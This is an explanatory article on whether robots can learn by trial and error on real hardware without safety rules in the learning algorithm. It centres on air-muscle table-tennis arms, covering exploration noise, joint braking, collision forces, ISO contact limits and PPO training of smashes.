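# Can robots learn by trial and error on real hardware without safety rules in the algorithm?

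## How trial-and-error learning can break a robot

Reinforcement learning is a type of machine learning in which a program improves at a task by trying actions and keeping those that earn a higher score. A bad action in a video game loses a few points, but a bad motor command on a physical robot can strip a gear, snap a cable or drive an arm into whatever is next to it. Engineers often respond by writing safety rules into the learning software. Some have instead relied on a robot body, motor limits or a workplace that can withstand the mistakes. Büchler, Guist and colleagues (2020) did this in *Learning to Play Table Tennis From Scratch using Muscular Robots*, using a fast arm with joints pulled by inflatable rubber muscles. The arm learned to smash balls with no safety term in its reward or learning algorithm.

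### One joint that learns

A robot with a single motorized elbow joint might have to swing its forearm to a target angle and hold it there. The *state* describes the joint at a given moment, here by its angle and speed. The *action* is the next command to the motor, such as "go to 42°". After each action, a formula that a person wrote in advance computes the *reward*, a number that is higher when the forearm is nearer the target. The *policy* is the rule that turns a state into an action, and is now usually a neural network. An *episode* is one attempt from start to reset. At 100 commands a second, a two-second episode contains 200 actions.

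Learning adjusts the network to increase an episode's total reward, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. This total doesn't account for the condition of the elbow. If the target is next to the joint's mechanical stop, flinging the forearm against the stop may earn a high total reward until an impact cracks the housing.

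The software can improve the policy in two broad ways. In model-based learning, it uses its trials to build a predictor of the robot ("at 40°, with this command, the elbow will be at 41° a hundredth of a second later") and then plans with it. Model-free learning skips the predictor and adjusts the policy, or an estimate of how much reward each action will bring, directly from what happened. In *How to Train Your Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a review of their own robot projects, Ibarz, Tan and colleagues (2021) report that a model-free method needed a little over two hours of robot time to learn to stack Lego blocks, while comparable experiments that used fitted models needed about ten minutes. Model-free learning is harder on the hardware because the robot makes more trials and the software has no forecast of the robot's motion with which to spot a crash before it happens.

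### Why the commands have to be noisy

A policy that always gives the same command in the same state yields no information about whether another command would work better. So the software adds exploration noise, a random offset on every command:

aₜ = μ(sₜ) + εₜ

Here μ(sₜ) is the action the policy outputs in state sₜ, and εₜ is random noise, drawn anew at each step from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. In *Smooth Exploration for Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Raffin, Kober and Stulp compared learning with and without this noise on four simulated walking and running machines. A four-legged "ant" scored about 3,390 with noise and 2,600 without. A two-legged walker did about equally well with or without noise, because the reward already guided it step by step. They also rated the roughness of the commands on a scale from 0, for a constant command, to 100, for one that jumps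 across its full range at every step. Noise raised the roughness of the ant's commands from 2.0 to 5.1.

The commands are rough because each one includes independent noise. The policy's own choice barely changes within a hundredth of a second, so the difference between two successive commands is nearly εₜ₊₁ − εₜ. The variances of independent quantities add, so this difference has a variance of 2σ² and a standard deviation of √2·σ. If σ is a modest 2° on the elbow, successive target angles typically differ by 2.8°. At 100 commands a second, the elbow would have to move at about 280° per second to keep up, in a direction that flips at random. At ten commands a second, the same noise would require only 28° per second. The forearm is too heavy to follow the faster commands, so it mostly trembles while the motor pushes back and forth and the gear teeth or cables take the load. This wears the robot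 but produces little exploration, because much of the noise cancels out before it moves the arm anywhere new.

Raffin and his co-authors saw this on a real humanoid robot's soft neck, which four tendons bend and turn. They had to stop the run with ordinary noise early because the high-frequency commands were rubbing the tendons against their bearings and would have broken them. The neck's safeguards did not prevent this wear. The software kept tendon forces between 10 and 40 newtons, a separate controller checked the motor current 3,000 times a second, and the reward included a small penalty for abrupt changes. However, a cap on force does not limit how often the force changes, and a penalty in the reward can smooth the policy's own choices but not the noise that the software adds afterwards.

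Smoother noise brings a different hazard. In *Fade to... Red?*, López and Cruz (2026) drove a simulated arm with noise alone, in episodes of 50 steps. With independent ("white") noise, the gripper's farthest distance from its starting point averaged 24.5 cm. With "red" noise, in which each offset stays close to the last, that average rose to 61.4 cm, while their measure of jerkiness fell from 2.35 to 0.12. The smoother motion would put less strain on the motors, but a gripper that travels two and a half times as far is more likely to reach the edge of its workspace, where the arm can hit its joint stops or furniture.

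### What breaks

Büchler, Calandra and Peters (2019), in *Learning to Control Highly Accelerated Ballistic Movements on Muscular Robots*, describe two ways a badly tuned controller can wreck a fast robot arm. It can drive a link into its joint limit at high speed or make the robot hit itself. It can also create internal forces large enough to tear parts such as cable connections, even if the arm touches nothing.

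*Learning Agile Soccer Skills for a Bipedal Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a 2023 paper on small football-playing humanoids, reports that energetic walking and kicking sent shocks from the foot up into the knee and broke the gears there. The robots also tended to lean forward because it made them faster, and on real ground they often lost their balance and fell.

Robots can collide with things even without exploration noise. *Scaling Online Exploration for Robot Agents* (2026) describes robots that run programs written by an AI agent. One robot swung the rear of its base into a cabinet during a turn the agent had planned, and an arm in an unusual posture drove its elbow into a camera. A robot also stopped when lifting a bucket from a squat overloaded its wrist, although it had not hit anything.

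Motors also overheat. Lupu, Spieler and colleagues (2026), in *The Open Ant*, estimated that the knee of their cheaper four-legged robot needs about 0.54 newton-metres of torque to hold the body up on two legs, but its motor has a nominal torque of 0.28. In a stress test, they stalled the joints with a heavy load and kept commanding the legs downward. One knee motor reached 72 °C after about half an hour and shut itself off. Without the shut-off, any damage would have come from repeating the command, since each one was harmless on its own.

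Gradual wear is the least dramatic failure and perhaps the hardest to design out in one go. In *Physical Atari*, Javed, Modayil and colleagues (2026) built a three-motor robot that plays video games by moving a real joystick. When screws worked loose, they glued them, but then the plastic gears inside the motors wore out. They switched to motors with metal gears, and in one build the plastic part joining the motor to the arm broke. Once the robot held together, the joystick wore out, although people use the same model for long periods without trouble. The motor's own position controller was moving too abruptly between the eighteen preset stick positions, and gentler settings fixed the problem. Exploration noise in the usual sense was not to blame, because the learning software could only choose among those presets.

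*Learning Gentle Object Manipulation with Curiosity-Driven Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) points out that trial-and-error methods wear down the robot's surroundings as well as the robot, because they need many trials and explore at random. This wear can change the task. Lupu and her co-authors found that their robot wore holes in its feet and ground fine dust off the wooden floor, which changed its grip while it was still learning to walk.

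### How much room a fast joint needs to stop

Speed makes the joint-limit problem much worse than intuition suggests. Suppose a joint turns at speed ω when the brakes come on, and the actuator slows it at a constant rate α. It stops after ω/α seconds. Its average speed while braking is ω/2, so the angle it covers is

θ = (ω/2) × (ω/α) = ω²/(2α)

At a given braking rate, a joint moving twice as fast needs four times the room to stop. The 2019 air-muscle arm reached a peak speed of about 1,500° per second and a peak acceleration of about 28,000° per second squared. If it braked at that same rate from top speed, it would turn 1,500² / 56,000, or about 40°, before stopping in roughly 54 milliseconds. With a tenth of the braking, it would need about 402°, which is more than a full turn and farther than any elbow can move.

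These figures are an illustration based on the arm's peak values. Büchler, Calandra and Peters did not measure a stop from top speed at peak deceleration. Elsewhere in the paper they give a top speed closer to 1,400° per second, which would make the angle 35°. Real braking also takes time to build up, and every hundredth of a second of delay at 1,500° per second adds 15°.

The factor of ten has some basis in real machines. Büchler and colleagues compare their air-muscle arm with the Barrett WAM, a motor-driven arm used in earlier work on robot table tennis. They give peak hand accelerations of 200 metres per second squared for their arm and 20 for the WAM, and top speeds of 12 and 3 metres per second. If each arm brakes as hard as it accelerates, the WAM stops from its top speed within about 23 cm and the air-muscle arm within 36 cm. The WAM is therefore in no special danger as long as it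 stays slow. To stop within 40° on a tenth of the braking, a joint must keep below about 470° per second, less than a third of 1,500. This is why safety checks interfere much less with grasping than with table tennis, where Büchler and colleagues argue that cautious settings remove the accelerations a player needs to reach a distant ball.

### What "no algorithmic constraints" means

Their table-tennis paper describes the learning as taking place "without safety constraints in the algorithm". The phrase is easy to read too broadly. A robot learns without algorithmic constraints when its learning software has none of the following:

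- a safety penalty, which subtracts reward for things like high acceleration, abrupt commands or closeness to a joint limit;
- a cost limit, which keeps a separate tally of dangerous events and holds it under a ceiling while the reward grows;
- an action filter, which smooths or clips the policy's commands before they reach the motors;
- a shield or a recovery policy, which replaces the policy's action when danger looks near.

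The football-playing humanoids fail this test because their reward included a penalty for torque peaks above 5 newton-metres at the joints prone to damage. The tendon-driven neck also fails because of its small penalty on abrupt changes. Some learning algorithms cap how far the policy may shift in one update, and Ibarz and colleagues mention such a cap in their discussion of safe learning. The cap does not count as a safety rule, because it steadies learning without regard to what happens to the hardware.

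The robot still has limits. Its air muscles could take 6 bar of pressure, but the builders allowed only 3, partly to make them last. Each muscle also has its own preset pressure range, which keeps the joints off their stops. A robot that learns without a model can still have many safety mechanisms. *Real-Time Model-Free Deep Reinforcement Learning for Force Control* (2023) describes six around a single actuator, which let learning run unattended for 12 hours overnight.

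A motor limit is hard to distinguish from an action filter, because a pressure range arguably also acts as a filter when it clips the policy's commands. One workable test is whether the limit would remain if a person controlled the robot instead of the policy. The pressure range would remain because it is part of how the muscles are set up, but a filter for smoothing exploration noise or a penalty in the reward would not. The test leaves some doubtful cases, but it helps establish whether the robot's setup or the learning algorithm prevented damage.

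### Where protection can sit

| Place | What it does | An example |
|---|---|---|
| Body | Withstands or absorbs the shock | Metal motor gears in place of plastic ones (Javed and colleagues) |
| Motor limits | Cap force, pressure or current | Tendon forces between 10 and 40 newtons (Raffin and colleagues) |
| Surroundings | Keep the robot and its objects where mistakes are cheap | A bin with raised sides, so that objects stay within reach (Ibarz and colleagues) |
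| Human | Stops, corrects or resets the robot | An operator's advice to stand up before lifting the bucket (*Scaling Online Exploration for Robot Agents*) |
| Algorithm | Penalises, limits or replaces dangerous actions | A penalty on torque peaks in the knee (*Learning Agile Soccer Skills*) |
| Simulator | Moves the mistakes off the hardware | A walking policy learned on a virtual copy of the robot (Lupu and colleagues) |

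Most experiments combine several of these, which makes it hard to say which one prevented damage. Each also has drawbacks. Lupu and her co-authors write that safety has to constrain either the robot's design or the algorithm. They chose the design and fitted larger motors than the robot needed, and they expect that more complex robots could take substantially more effort. Human help reaches its limit sooner. Ibarz and colleagues recall two projects, one with a hockey puck and one with a walking robot, in which people reset every trial by hand. Both ended with fewer than 1,000 trials because the people resetting them had begun to get back pain.

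A measure that protects the robot may not protect the people near it. Metal gears, for example, make a robot sturdier but do not make it less dangerous to someone in its way. A soft arm that gives when pushed should hurt a person less than a rigid one, but the 2019 arm moved its hand at up to 12 metres per second, and the pressure ranges that keep its elbow off the stop do not keep a bystander out of the racket's path. The table-tennis paper concludes that the robot can train without human supervision, but its argument is about joint limits. Keeping people safe takes other means, such as distance, barriers and a stop button, even when the algorithm has safety rules. *SafeExplorer* (2026) presents a method for reducing falls during learning and tests it in simulation. It lists hardware safety mechanisms, human supervision, emergency stops and formal validation as requirements for complete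 safety, and states that the method replaces none of them.

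## How air muscles keep a fast arm from damaging itself

The arm that learned to smash table-tennis balls has eight air muscles and can turn in two ways at the shoulder and two at the elbow (counted here as four joints). The muscles sit in the robot's base and pull on the joints through cords, so the arm itself weighs less than 700 grams. *A Lightweight Robotic Arm with Pneumatic Muscles for Robot Learning* (Büchler, Ott and Peters, 2016) introduced the design, and Büchler, Calandra and Peters tuned its controller by trial and error in their 2019 paper. In both papers, the muscle that opposes a motion also brakes it, without software having to detect the danger first.

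### How an air muscle pulls

An air muscle is a rubber tube inside a braided sleeve. Air pressure widens the tube, and because the threads of the sleeve barely stretch, the sleeve has to get shorter as it gets wider. One thread is enough to show the geometry. Suppose it winds n times around a tube of diameter D and length L. If the tube is slit lengthwise and flattened, the thread becomes the long side of a right triangle, so

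L² + (nπD)² = T²

where T is the fixed length of the thread. Take a muscle whose triangle has sides L = 4 and nπD = 3, with a thread of length 5. When air makes the tube a third wider, the sides become 3 and 4, and the muscle has lost a quarter of its length.

The pull follows from the same triangle. Air at pressure p does work as the tube's volume grows, and the muscle delivers that work by shortening. Leaving out friction and the stiffness of the rubber, the pull is

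F = p(3L² − T²)/(4πn²)

The pull is proportional to the pressure, but it also depends heavily on length. In the example, the bracket equals 23 at the starting length (3 × 16 − 25) and only 2 after the muscle has shortened by a quarter (3 × 9 − 25). At constant pressure, the muscle therefore loses more than nine tenths of its pull as it shortens. This means a long, stretched muscle can hold back a short one at much higher pressure.

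Speed matters too. Büchler and colleagues point out that air muscles partly follow the Hill model, an equation for biological muscle:

(F + a)(V + b) = b(F₀ + a)

Here V is the speed of shortening, F₀ is the greatest pull at a standstill, and a and b are constants for each muscle. The pull falls from F₀ at V = 0 to zero at V = bF₀/a, so a muscle that is already moving the joint quickly has less force left to speed it up.

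These muscles are still very strong for such a light arm. Each is 20 mm across and can pull with up to 1,200 newtons at 6 bar, about six times the push of an ordinary air piston of that diameter. At the 3 bar the builders allowed, the calculated force is roughly half that.

### Why each joint needs two muscles

An air muscle can only pull, and it breaks if something curls it up. A second muscle has to pull the joint back, and the two form an antagonistic pair. With constant pressure in both muscles, the joint moves until their pulls cancel and then stays there, whereas a motor with a constant command keeps turning the joint. Büchler and colleagues describe this as the difference between an actuator that settles at a position and one that settles at a speed.

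A simplified joint shows how this keeps the arm off its stops. Let x be the joint's position, with the stops at x = −1 and x = +1. Muscle A pulls toward +1 and muscle B toward −1. Each pulls in proportion to its pressure and weakens steadily as it shortens, so A pulls with p_A(1 − x) and B with p_B(1 + x). The pulls are equal at

x = (p_A − p_B)/(p_A + p_B)

If A has 3 bar and B has none, the joint rests at x = 1, against the stop. If B always keeps at least 1 bar, the farthest resting position is x = 2/4, halfway to the stop. Lowering the maximum pressure also keeps the joint farther from the stop. With 2 bar in A and 1 bar in B, it rests a third of the way there.

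Büchler and colleagues give each of the eight muscles its own minimum and maximum pressure. When one muscle pulls the arm, the minimum pressure keeps the opposing muscle taut, so that it resists more and more as the motion stretches it. The maximum pressure limits how hard the first muscle can pull.

### What happens when the command jumps

A fast joint swings past its final resting position, so it can exceed its limits even when that position is within them. The most violent single command takes one muscle from minimum to maximum pressure and the other from maximum to minimum at the same time.

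Suppose friction and air flow take energy out of each swing of the simplified joint, so that a swing ends 40% as far from the resting position as it began. With a range of 1 to 3 bar, the joint starts at rest at −0.5 and its new resting position is +0.5. It begins 1.0 away, overshoots by 0.4 and turns around at 0.9, still short of the stop.

If the command reverses exactly when the joint turns around, the resting position jumps back to −0.5, now 1.4 away from the joint. The joint would overshoot to −1.06, so it hits the other stop. Well-timed reversals add energy, just as well-timed pushes drive a swing higher. The table gives the results for different minimum pressures, with the maximum fixed at 3 bar.

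| Minimum pressure | Farthest resting position | Farthest point after one full step | Farthest point with perfectly timed reversals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 bar | 1.00 | Hits the stop | Hits the stop |
| 0.5 bar | 0.71 | Hits the stop | Hits the stop |
| 1 bar | 0.50 | 0.90 | Hits the stop |
| 1.5 bar | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.78 |

These numbers are only an illustration. The real arm's muscles pull nonlinearly, and its valves need about a quarter of a second to go from 0 to 3 bar. But the numbers show why Büchler and colleagues allow "any stable pressure trajectory", including sudden steps, and why the word "stable" matters. They also show that widening the safety margin by raising the minimum pressure reduces the joint's reach.

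On the real arm, the builders tested the full step on two of the four joints by setting one muscle of each pair to its minimum and the other to its maximum, then swapping them. The tip of the arm reached 12 metres per second and the faster joint accelerated at about 28,000° per second squared, without damage. They found no other command that brought the arm as close to its joint limits or moved it as fast. This is good evidence that single steps in those two joints are safe, but the builders searched by hand, so they cannot rule out a worse sequence of commands.

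The cords and their connections also survived the test. The builders think this is because the muscles are back-drivable, meaning they give when the arm pulls on them. Many geared motors resist instead, which puts more of the force on the gears and connections.

### Tuning the controller without avoiding bad trials

The 2019 experiment used this protection to let a computer search for good controller settings on the robot itself. The arm had to follow a set movement resembling a table-tennis stroke, drawing back slowly over two seconds, swinging forward within one second and returning. A person had already spent two hours tuning the controller by hand.

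The controller computes one command, u, for each joint a hundred times a second. One part of the command reacts to errors by adding up the position error, the speed error and the accumulated position error, each multiplied by a number called a gain. Another part uses three more gains and depends only on the planned position, speed and acceleration, so it can act before an error appears. The search set these six gains for each joint, along with the joint's *co-contraction*, p₀, which determines how hard the two muscles pull against each other. In total, it set 28 numbers across all the joints.

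The software then turns u into a pressure for each muscle:

p = p_min + (p_max − p_min)(p₀ ± c·u)

One muscle gets the plus sign and the other the minus sign. The software first clips u to between −1 and 1, and c shrinks as p₀ moves away from 0.5, so both pressures stay within the allowed range. With p₀ = 0.5, u can vary each muscle's pressure across the whole range. With p₀ = 0.9, each muscle's pressure stays in the top fifth of the range, which makes the joint stiff but leaves little room to steer it.

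Büchler and colleagues chose the settings by Bayesian optimization, a method for finding good settings from a small number of expensive trials. It works as follows:

1. The robot performs the stroke with one group of settings, and the software computes a score from the position and speed errors.
2. A statistical model uses all the scores so far to estimate the score of every untried group, along with how uncertain each estimate is.
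3. The software picks the group with the largest *expected improvement*, which is the amount by which it should beat the best score so far, averaged over that uncertainty.
4. The robot tries this group, and the cycle repeats.

The method learns by trial and error, but it is not reinforcement learning in the sense used elsewhere on this subject. It changes a handful of settings between strokes, while a policy with exploration noise can try something new at every time step. The model in the method's second step predicts scores, not the arm's motion, so it cannot predict whether a trial will be violent.

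They tuned one joint at a time, with 200 trials each. After about 60 trials, the score for each joint had improved at least tenfold over its random starting point. The arm also followed the stroke more closely with the final settings than with the expert's. The paper gives the tracking errors without a unit, but they are presumably in degrees.

| Joint | Error after tuning by hand | Error after Bayesian optimization | Reduction |
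|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.1 | 3.3 | 73% |
| 2 | 11.1 | 2.0 | 82% |
| 3 | 7.2 | 3.7 | 48% |
| 4 | 3.5 | 2.1 | 39% |

They attribute much of the gain to trials that would have broken an ordinary motor-driven arm, because the search could learn from these too. This is plausible, but the comparison with hand tuning does not test it. A direct test would run the same search twice, once with the violent trials and once without.

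### The cap on the gains

Some of the settings made the arm unstable. A high gain makes the controller respond strongly to a small error, but its measurement is always at least one step old, and the air pressure takes even longer to change. So the controller keeps pulling after the joint has passed its target, then pulls too hard the other way, and the arm starts to swing back and forth as the simplified joint did.

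Büchler and colleagues accept such swings as long as they stay within the joint limits, and call them *bounded instabilities*. They argue that a motor-driven arm would probably break from the internal forces alone. The swings become dangerous when the controller drives the arm at its natural frequency and adds energy on every cycle, because the pressure range then no longer guarantees that the joint stops in time. To prevent this, they limited the feedback gains that the search could use. They chose the limit from experience with the arm rather than calculating it.

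As a fallback, if a swing grew, a person could let the air out of the muscles and hold the arm still by hand. This is feasible only because the arm is so light and yields when pushed. The paper concludes that the pressure and parameter limits together prevented damage. The muscles let the arm survive a much larger set of experiments, though not every controller was safe.

### A sturdier second arm

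The original arm's cords run through *Bowden tubes*, flexible sleeves like those on bicycle brakes. Rubbing inside the sleeves wears the parts and makes the arm harder to control. Guist, Schneider and colleagues (2024), in *Safe & Accurate at Speed with Tendons*, built a successor called PAMY2 with low-friction plastic sleeves, oiled cords and ball bearings in the joints. The muscles stay in the base, and the moving parts weigh about 1.3 kg, nearly twice the weight of the first arm, partly because ball bearings are heavier than the sliding bearings they replaced.

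To compare the sleeves, they connected two muscles through each kind and pulled the cord back and forth 3.33 times a second for half an hour, or about 6,000 times. A thermal camera showed that the new sleeve stayed much cooler, which means less of the muscles' work went into friction.

Guist and colleagues then ran the whole arm for about 25 days. Before each episode, the software drew a random mixture of waves with frequencies up to 10 cycles a second, which it sent to the muscles as target pressures. It also sent jumps between fixed pressures at lower and higher speeds. Each episode included a standard reset movement, after which the software recorded where the arm came to rest. The resting position stayed steady over the 25 days, and its spread shrank slightly. They found no significant signs of wear or damage.

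The 25-day run was an unusually long test of fast random motion, but it didn't test reinforcement learning. It is better evidence of whether the cords and muscles last than of what a policy will do with them. The commands were *open-loop*, meaning that they did not depend on what the arm was doing. Under random commands, the arm may spend little time near a joint limit, whereas a policy returns to any place that earns reward. When the same arm learned table tennis, the policy often pushed against the limits, and the arm's builders added a small penalty to the reward to protect it from wear.

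### What happens in a collision

A light arm also hits less hard. Guist and colleagues measured this by driving PAMY2 into a device with a force sensor, a spring and a rubber cover, which can imitate the stiffness and hardness of different body parts. They made contact near the robot's centre so that most of its mass would contribute to the impact. PAMY2 produced peak forces similar to those another group had measured on two motor-driven arms, the Franka Panda and the UR5e, but at almost four times the speed.

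An idealized collision shows how much lighter PAMY2 must be to do this. Suppose that a mass m hits a spring of stiffness k at speed v. At the moment it stops, all its energy of motion is in the spring, which has been squeezed by a distance d:

½mv² = ½kd²

So d = v√(m/k), and the peak force is

F = kd = v√(km)

When an arm hits a spring, the force is proportional to the arm's speed but only to the square root of its mass, so doubling the speed doubles the force, while doubling the mass raises it by about 41%. An arm moving four times as fast as another must therefore have one sixteenth of the mass to hit the same spring equally hard. If "almost four" means 3.8, the figure is about one fourteenth.

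The m in this formula is the *effective mass*, the part of the arm's mass that acts on the other object at the point of contact. It depends on the arm's posture and the direction of the blow, so the ratio does not mean that PAMY2 weighs a sixteenth as much as a Panda. Motors near the joints add a lot to the effective mass because they move with the arm, whereas PAMY2's muscles stay in the base. The give in the air muscles also helps, but Guist and colleagues say the peak force depends mainly on inertia.

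The spring formula also shows why this arm is not safe around people at full speed. Guist and colleagues list a stiffness of 25 newtons per millimetre and a pain threshold of 280 newtons for the chest. At PAMY2's top racket speed of 12 metres per second, an effective mass of 22 grams is enough to reach that threshold, and a table-tennis racket alone weighs several times that. A real chest can move away from the blow, which would reduce the force, but not nearly enough to make up the difference.

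Guist and colleagues warn that PAMY2 could still seriously injure someone if it struck them with full force at high speed. They suggest adding sensors, algorithmic safeguards or other mechanisms. Büchler and colleagues, who built the first arm, did not intend it for work alongside people, because a pair of tensed muscles stores energy that it can release suddenly into whatever is nearby.

### The contact limits for people

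The pain thresholds come from ISO's *Robots and robotic devices* (2016), technical specification ISO/TS 15066, which covers industrial robots that share a workspace with people. Some of the research behind such limits took place at the University of Mainz, where researchers slowly pressed a small plunger against people to map where pain begins. DGUV, the umbrella body of Germany's statutory accident insurers, describes the project in *Medical/biomechanical requirements*.

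The limits on contact between a robot and a person depend on whether the person can move away. IBF Solutions, a machine-safety consultancy, explains that a *quasi-static* contact traps a body part, such as a hand against a table, while a *transient* contact pushes it aside. The limits cover pressure as well as force because a sharp edge can injure someone at a force that would be harmless from a padded surface.

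Most of the 2016 requirements are now in ISO's *Robotics* (2025), the second edition of ISO 10218-2, the main standard for industrial robot installations. The contact limits are in Annex M, which is labeled "informative", ISO's term for guidance rather than requirements. The main text still has sections on limiting a robot's power and force and on checking the biomechanical limits, so limiting contact forces is not optional, but the numerical limits have a weaker status than the clauses in the main text.

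The new edition also drops the term "collaborative robot", because safety depends on the whole application, including the tool, the workpiece and the task, and nobody can certify an arm as collaborative on its own. This applies to the air-muscle arm, which could be fairly harmless while moving slowly with a foam ball and dangerous while swinging a racket.

The 2016 specification remains in print, but ISO moved it to the stage "to be revised" in June 2025. Work began the same month on a replacement for its data on the human body, so those numbers may change. *Collaborative Safety*, from the German standards organisation DIN, lists the replacement as ISO/AWI 15066-1.

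Both documents cover industrial robots. The 2025 standard counts laboratories as industrial workplaces but excludes consumer products and service robots that the public can approach. A robot that learned in someone's home would need other rules, even if its builders used the same force limits.

### What air muscles cost

Motors remain popular partly because they are much easier to control. An air muscle shows *hysteresis*, meaning that its length at 2 bar depends on whether the pressure has just risen or fallen to 2 bar. Its behaviour also changes as the rubber warms up and wears, so a command that puts the elbow at 40° in the morning may put it at a different angle in the afternoon. A pressure range needs some margin for this drift too.

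The muscles are also slow to change direction. In the first arm's early controller, the opposing muscle was kept at its minimum pressure and had to take up slack before it moved the joint. Because the error remained during this delay, the controller raised the pressure further and then overshot. Tensing both muscles reduces the slack but adds friction in the cords. The best balance varied by joint. In the 2019 search, the successful settings clustered at a co-contraction of 0.9 to 1 for the first joint but 0.2 to 0.5 for the third.

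Guist and colleagues sent each of PAMY2's joints ten signals that contained the same frequencies in different alignments. A perfectly linear joint, whose response is proportional to the command, would respond to each frequency in the same way every time. PAMY2 came closer to this than the first arm did. Its responses varied less relative to their size, most clearly in the first two joints. Guist and colleagues still say that air-muscle robots cannot match the precision and repeatability of motor-driven ones.

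These drawbacks make a learning method more attractive, because it does not need an accurate formula for the muscles. They also make the protection more useful for a fast stroke, where a few degrees of error may be tolerable, than for a task such as fitting a small part into a tight hole.

### Is a pressure range just a safety rule in another place?

A good deal of evidence supports the objection that this arm still has safety constraints and that its builders merely moved them out of the algorithm. Büchler and colleagues gave "safety precautions" as one reason for capping the pressure at 3 bar. In the 2019 experiment, people chose the pressure ranges so that the arm would not hit its own base, and a line of software enforced them by clipping the command. A person had to know where the danger was before the learning started, much as someone does when writing a shield.

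The tuning experiment had two more restrictions that are hard to describe as hardware. The search was restricted to gains within limits chosen to keep instabilities bounded, so it could not propose the most dangerous controllers. Its score also included a small penalty whenever the controller produced a command outside the allowed range. Büchler and colleagues treat the penalty as a way to keep the search well behaved, but on a strict reading, the 2019 experiment used algorithmic constraints.

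Limiting the air pressure protects the arm because the muscles themselves brake the joint. The software sets the lower and upper pressure limits, and as the joint moves toward its stop, the opposing muscle stretches and pulls harder, which turns the joint around. Clipping commands alone would not protect most robots. If a motor is limited to a tenth of its maximum torque, a constant command can still drive the joint into its stop, though the impact will be gentler.

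A motor-driven arm can imitate this if its software limits the target angle, but its controller then has to measure the joint angle, start braking in time and have enough torque to stop the arm. An air muscle starts resisting without any angle measurement. It does depend on the valves to hold the minimum pressure, and a leak or a snapped cord on the opposing side would remove this resistance.

The range also leaves the policy much freer than most safety rules would. It doesn't slow the arm near a limit, forbid sudden commands or replace an action that looks dangerous. A full step between the two ends of the range produced the 12-metre-per-second swing.

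The objection is therefore right that people supplied safety knowledge in advance, but the muscles reduce how much they have to know. People can set a safe minimum and maximum for each muscle without having to predict what every action will do in every state.

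## Learning table-tennis smashes with no safety terms

In the 2019 experiment, a computer chose one set of controller settings for each stroke. Büchler and colleagues then had a neural network control the air muscles directly, sending commands a hundred times a second. The network started with random weights and had no demonstrations to copy. A launcher fired balls across a table, and the arm had to hit each one back to a target point on the far side. In one experiment the reward depended only on where the ball landed, and in another it also rose with the ball's speed.

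### What the policy senses and controls

At each step the policy receives 22 numbers: the ball's position and velocity in three dimensions, the angle and speed of each of the four joints, and the air pressure in each of the eight muscles. It outputs eight numbers, each raising or lowering the target pressure of one muscle. The policy therefore has to learn how the pressures move the racket.

The exploration noise is part of the policy. For each muscle, the network outputs the centre of a bell curve, and the software draws the change in pressure from that curve at every step.

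Each action is a change in pressure, so the noise accumulates. Suppose it alters a target pressure by about 1% of the allowed range per step. If the steps are independent, the typical drift grows with the square root of their number, reaching 5% of the range after 25 steps and 10% after 100, unless the policy corrects it. This resembles the "red" noise that López and Cruz tested in simulation, which moved an arm farther but less jerkily than independent noise. Some of the protection may therefore come from using pressure changes as actions, though Büchler and colleagues did not test how much. Using changes as actions would also make the commands to a motor-driven arm less jerky.

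### How the policy improves

The learning algorithm was PPO (*proximal policy optimization*), a widely used model-free method. It collects a batch of strokes with the current policy and computes each action's *advantage*, A, which is the reward that followed the action minus the reward expected from that state. It then makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

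A single batch can mislead, because a poor action may have come just before a lucky hit. PPO limits the damage by comparing the probability of each action under the new and old policies. If ρ is the new probability divided by the old one, PPO maximizes the average of

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A)

where "clip" holds ρ between the two limits and ε is a small number such as 0.2. With that value, the software gains nothing by making a successful action more than 20% likelier in one update. The cap does not protect the arm: if a violent swing earns a high reward, PPO makes it more likely just as it would a gentle one.

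Büchler and colleagues set the discount factor γ to 0.9999. A stroke lasts about 100 steps, and 0.9999¹⁰⁰ is 0.99, so a reward at the end counts almost fully toward the actions at the start. The policy can therefore learn to start by drawing the racket back, even though this brings no immediate reward.

### A reward that pays for speed

The software gives one reward per stroke. If the racket misses the ball, the reward is

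r = −(smallest distance between ball and racket)

so a miss by 10 cm scores better than a miss by 50 cm. This gives a random policy something to improve on before it ever hits a ball. If the racket touches the ball, the reward depends on the task:

- for a return, r = 1 − c·d^(3/4)
- for a smash, r = (1 − c·d^(3/4)) × v

Here d is the distance between the landing point and the target, and v is the ball's highest speed after the hit. The constant c is 1 divided by the distance from the racket's starting position to the target. The exponent makes small improvements near the target count for more. The reward for a hit never falls below −0.2, because a ball that comes off the edge of the racket can fly far away at high speed, which would otherwise make the reward hugely negative.

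An example shows how strongly the smash formula favours speed. Suppose the racket starts 2.5 metres from the target, so that c is 0.4.

| Ball speed | Distance from target | Return reward | Smash reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s | 0 m | 1.00 | 5.0 |
| 5 m/s | 0.3 m | 0.84 | 4.2 |
| 12 m/s | 0.3 m | 0.84 | 10.1 |
| 12 m/s | 1 m | 0.60 | 7.2 |

A ball at 12 metres per second scores higher than a ball at 5 metres per second that lands exactly on the target, as long as the faster ball lands within about 1.65 metres of the target. The opponent's half of the table is only 1.37 metres long and 1.53 metres wide, so the faster ball can miss the table and still score higher. The formula uses the point where the ball comes down to table height, even if that point is off the table.

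Büchler and colleagues deliberately left safety penalties out of both rewards, partly because such penalties can steer the policy toward a worse stroke.

### A real arm and a recorded ball

Büchler and colleagues trained a real robot arm with simulated balls, a method they call *hybrid sim and real* training. Using real balls would have required a machine to collect thousands of them and feed them back to the launcher. The researchers did not simulate the arm as well because they had no model of its muscles that they considered good enough.

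They first recorded 100 flights of real balls with cameras. The launcher's settings stayed the same, but the balls still bounced at places spread over about 50 cm along the table. By the time they came within reach of the racket, they varied by about 40 cm sideways and 50 cm in height, so one fixed swing could not hit them all. Each training stroke then went as follows:

1. The software picks one of the recorded flights at random and replays it.
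2. At every step, it reads the real arm's sensors and puts a virtual copy of the arm in the same position.
3. The policy receives the state of the real arm and the recorded ball, and changes the target pressures in the real muscles.
4. If the virtual racket touches the ball, the rest of the recording no longer applies. The software calculates the rebound and simulates the ball's flight from there.
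5. The software computes the reward, and the real arm moves back to its starting position, which takes two to four seconds.

During training, the arm swings at full speed, but no real ball touches the racket. The simulator does not have to predict how the arm moves because it uses the real arm's movement at every step.

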